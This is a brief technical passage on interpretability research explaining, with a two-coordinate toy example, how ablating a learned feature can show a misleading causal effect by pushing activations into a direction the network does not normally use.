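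Ablation is the most common of these controls, but a large effect can still mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case of this from Makelov and colleagues, which an activation with two coordinates can illustrate. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0, but changing it would affect later layers. A feature along (0.71, 0.71) tracks number perfectly. Ablating it on a singular subject turns (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5), which changes the output through the second coordinate, which the network doesn't normally use. The feature has a correct label and a causal effect, yet it plays no part in how the network handles number. To catch this, a researcher can compare the edited activations with those the network computes on real text, where the second coordinate is always 0.
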